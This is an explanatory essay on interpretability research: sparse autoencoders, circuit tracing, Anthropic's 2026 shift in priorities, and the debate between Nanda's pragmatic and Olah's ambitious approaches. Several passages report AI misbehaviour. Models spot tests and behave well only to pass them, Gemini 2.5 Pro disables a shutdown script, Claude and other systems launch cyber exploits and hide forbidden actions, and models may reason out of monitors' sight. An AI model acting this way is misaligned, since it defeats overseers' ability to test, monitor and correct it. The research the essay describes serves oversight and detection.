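The first step picks out the features that are present, and the second uses them to approximate the original activations. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction error, ‖a − a′‖², and a penalty for using features, λΣfᵢ. A larger λ means fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. They look at the texts that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents, or have another AI model do this.

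Anthropic first reported success with a one-layer transformer in 2023. In one run, the team broke down a layer of 512 neurons into about 4,000 features, many of them much easier to understand than the neurons. A year later, it found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some represented subtle concepts, such as "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating".

The features also affected what the model did. When the team strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a list of matching texts, because it shows that the feature does something in the model and isn't just a pattern the researchers noticed.

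But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, 30 million is at most about 3% of the total, which is plenty for research but far too few for an argument that depends on a complete list. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later reported that sparse autoencoders had also done poorly on some practical tasks. Researchers at Anthropic still use them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a group from its fellowship programme called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new variety.

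### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can identify a model's features without knowing how the model uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another as the model answers a prompt. Four of the Framework paper's 25 authors worked on the paper: Olah, Henighan, Jones and Conerly.

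The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the model's MLP layers and do roughly the same work using features people could understand. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features influenced which others and how these led to the answer.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude correctly answered Austin, but it might have found Texas first and then its capital, or it might have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to be using both methods. To test the two-step route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California. The model then answered Sacramento, which showed that Texas was a real step in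 the computation.

This was the kind of explanation Olah had been asking for, in a commercial model with all its MLP layers. But Anthropic said that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

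They also left out part of what the Framework paper had explained. As that paper had done, they froze the attention patterns to make the rest of the model easier to analyse. Their graphs could show what information an attention head had moved, but not why the head had attended where it did, which is the more interesting part of how an induction head works.

### The change of priorities in December 2026

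On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that fully decomposing neural networks was no longer its main focus. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of these networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved much of its effort to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

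One reason was that developers may be losing an easier way to monitor their models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. This works less well if a model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read activations directly could help developers monitor the thinking that models don't write down.

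Another reason was that models had started to misbehave outside the laboratory. In 2025, Amodei wrote that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. By the end of 2026, according to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted, a natural question for interpretability researchers. The team also wanted to predict how training would shape a model's behaviour, so it kept up some basic research on how models think and generalise.

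The natural language autoencoder is a good example of the newer work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies received a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation was to the original. A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a long list of features to interpret, whereas this method gives them text they can read immediately.

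During pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Testers need to know this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. None of the paper's 20 authors had worked on the Framework paper.

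Lindsey still writes of the need to improve and evaluate tools that read activations, which suggests that Anthropic is unlikely to reach its 2027 goal on time. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change of direction a year before Anthropic, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Lindsey wrote the update for the team, so it isn't evidence that Olah has given up on full understanding. It is also consistent with what Olah said in 2021, when one of his fallbacks was already to catch some problems some of the time.

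## Nanda at Google DeepMind, and where he and Olah part

Nanda went on to lead the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He once hoped for a complete understanding of a large model, but he no longer expects anyone to achieve it. His main plan is now the one Olah described as a fallback.

### From Anthropic to DeepMind

Nanda studied at Cambridge and did several research internships before he joined Anthropic, where Olah became his boss. By February 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, Nanda had left Anthropic to do independent research and produce teaching material for newcomers to the field. He also wrote TransformerLens after leaving.

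One paper from this period, "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability", is about a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Networks sometimes "grok" tasks like this: they memorise their training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, start to get new ones right. Nanda worked out the network's algorithm from its weights. It treated each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles using trigonometric identities such as

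cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Nobody had designed this method. Nanda told Filan that once he understood the finished network, the explanation of what happened during training "just fell out".

He then joined DeepMind as an individual researcher and took over the interpretability team when its lead stepped down. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, describes him in its profile *Neel Nanda* as a senior research scientist who leads the team and has supervised about 50 of the programme's alumni. The profile is undated, so it is only weak evidence that he still had the job in late 2026.

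### How his hopes changed

In the AXRP interview, Nanda described several levels of success. At the modest end, a team might spend two years searching one system for signs that it was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers didn't want. Being able to tell within a day whether a system was deceptive would be more useful, and automating the check or building it into training would be better still. He also thought it could be a mistake to be too goal-directed in basic science, because results often prove useful in ways nobody predicted. He worried most that the research might succeed and help companies build more powerful AI.

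MATS dates Nanda's growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. In July 2025, he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He said the attempt had been worth making, but the idea that researchers could fully understand a model "hasn't really panned out". He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

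He had also given up on the kind of safety argument that "Toy Models of Superposition" gave as a reason for seeking a complete list of features. He no longer thought anyone would understand enough of a model to say that the unexplained part was too small to contain any deception.

### A method for partial understanding

In December 2025, Nanda's team set out its alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argues that a project should start from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. One such problem is that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The models that worry the team most don't exist yet, so researchers need a proxy task, which they can measure on a current model to track progress on the real problem. They should try the simplest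 techniques first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then testing what they have found. The test should not depend on interpretability's own concepts. If a researcher claims that a feature represents awareness of being tested, a label that seems to fit is weak evidence, and they would do better to show that changing the activations changes what the model does.

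The main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team responded with activation steering. They compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that roughly represented "this is a test", and subtracted this steering vector from the activations as the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

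This result was useful despite very incomplete understanding of the model. One pair of prompts was enough to make the vector, and sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better. But the 8% is hard to interpret. The vector might have represented misbehaviour as well as tests, although Nanda's team doubts it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. The experiment is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

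The project also did not follow the order Nanda's team recommends. It began when Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that people were really using it. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. Nanda and his colleagues reply that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so it can explore more freely than most.

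One of DeepMind's own investigations fits the method better. While solving maths problems in a test environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers investigated without needing to look inside the model. They read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

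### What sparse autoencoders could and couldn't do

The first disagreement is about whether anyone can understand a network almost completely. Nanda's doubts come partly from his team's work on sparse autoencoders during much of 2024. The team had judged the autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of active features. The researchers later thought this had taught them little, because nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

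They learned more when they gave the autoencoders a job. In "Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks" (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them with linear probes at detecting harmful requests. A linear probe takes a model's activations a and computes a score,

s = w · a + b

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. The requests came with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and the researchers tested both methods on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They had expected a few readable features to generalise better than a probe that used all the activations. But the linear probes won, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

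In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said that probes had detected harmful intentions 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but that people would be more impressed than they should be. The probes detect whether a request is harmful, not whether the model intends harm. They work because a jailbroken model still represents the request as harmful, even while helping with it. He added that attackers would try to fool the probes, which hardly anyone had yet done.

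Sparse autoencoders also did badly in other tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels, Nanda and colleagues at first thought autoencoders were good at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simpler methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose features the researchers already knew. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

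Sparse autoencoders do better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In what seems to be the exercise Amodei cited, the flaw was a hidden goal. A team with a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York finished before the others, on the Pacific coast, had started work. Nanda's team praises the exercise but notes that the researchers also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions were little more than a clever text search.

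These results are strong evidence against relying on current sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence that networks are unreadable. Researchers built the autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too confusing to study, and in 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay in October 2026. He treats each neuron as having two "poles", one for positive activations and one for negative. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, by their most generous measure.

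Cammarata thinks researchers mistook neurons whose single job had broadened for neurons with several unrelated jobs. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the texts it responded to at the end might think the neuron had unrelated meanings. He also retrained InceptionV1, the vision network from *Zoom In*, with modern improvements to its architecture, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He calls all this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

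The companion paper is more systematic. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

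Random text is an easy comparison, and the 73% applies only to strong activations, but two other groups reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so its output makes sense even though its inputs seem unrelated. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

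This is real progress on the obstacle Elhage and colleagues named in the Framework paper, which was that they could rarely say what an MLP neuron responded to. It doesn't mean people can now understand a whole model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A person could understand each of those neurons and still be unable to follow what they do together. testingthewaters (2026) also points out, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished architectures.

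The findings also fit the view of Nanda's team better than one might expect. The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which drives much of their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends most on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. The messier rules may lie in the weak activations, which a complete account would also have to cover.

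Neurons have also had mixed results on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons need no extra training or labels, so they could be useful when nobody has examples of the problem.

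### Whether partial understanding is enough

The second disagreement is about what safety requires. In 2021, Olah hoped that full understanding would let people be confident that a powerful system wasn't deceiving them. In 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that neither interpretability nor anything else could guarantee this, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them. These were separate statements, and the two men don't seem to have debated the question in public, although Olah spoke remotely at an interpretability workshop soon after Nanda's team published its post (Olah 2025, *Reflections on Interpretability*).

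Nanda would combine several imperfect safeguards. Interpretability could help developers test a model, monitor it with little computation while people use it, and investigate when something goes wrong. As Wiblin summarizes the argument, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps. This is reasonable if the safeguards miss different things, but having several doesn't help much if a capable model can hide from all of them at once.

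Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His main objection is that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. Future AI will probably be very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will fail. He also argues that ambitious research does get good feedback, because researchers can check whether a circuit explains a behaviour by disabling everything outside it. His group explained some behaviours with circuits of only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. In 2022, explaining a behaviour of roughly the same complexity had taken more than two dozen whole attention heads. But his group found these circuits in new models it had trained to be more interpretable, and it has yet to show that the approach works on existing ones.

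One commenter on Gao's post made what may be the best argument for the ambitious approach. If developers use a tool to catch bad behaviour and then adjust the model until the tool no longer detects any, they may end up with a model that hides its thoughts from the tool. This limits how far anyone can rely on partial tools. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and it could let developers fix the cause. Another commenter doubted that such understanding is possible, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. The commenter asked how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if its defenders will settle for answers that are merely more reliable.

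Others objected to judging interpretability research by its usefulness. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, pointed out that Galileo had no practical reason to turn his telescope on the sky. Bau thinks interpretability's most important job is to expand what people understand, which is close to Olah's hope for microscope AI. The pragmatic approach doesn't exclude this hope, since Bau and Nanda both admire a study in which chess grandmasters learned a new concept from DeepMind's AlphaZero. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

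In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, especially before they made them. He wanted more research aimed at something fundamental, partly because if it works, people will know in advance that it has. Rohin Shah, Nanda's colleague at DeepMind, answered that most progress comes from small improvements. He thought that monitoring models' written reasoning, or research on how they reason, could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, but he conceded that people might not know beforehand that they had solved the problem.

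Olah's case for full understanding depends on the same point. Nanda's methods might well distinguish the two models in Olah's example, one trying to help and the other trying to win approval. But if developers used those methods and found no sign of approval-seeking, they still couldn't rule it out.
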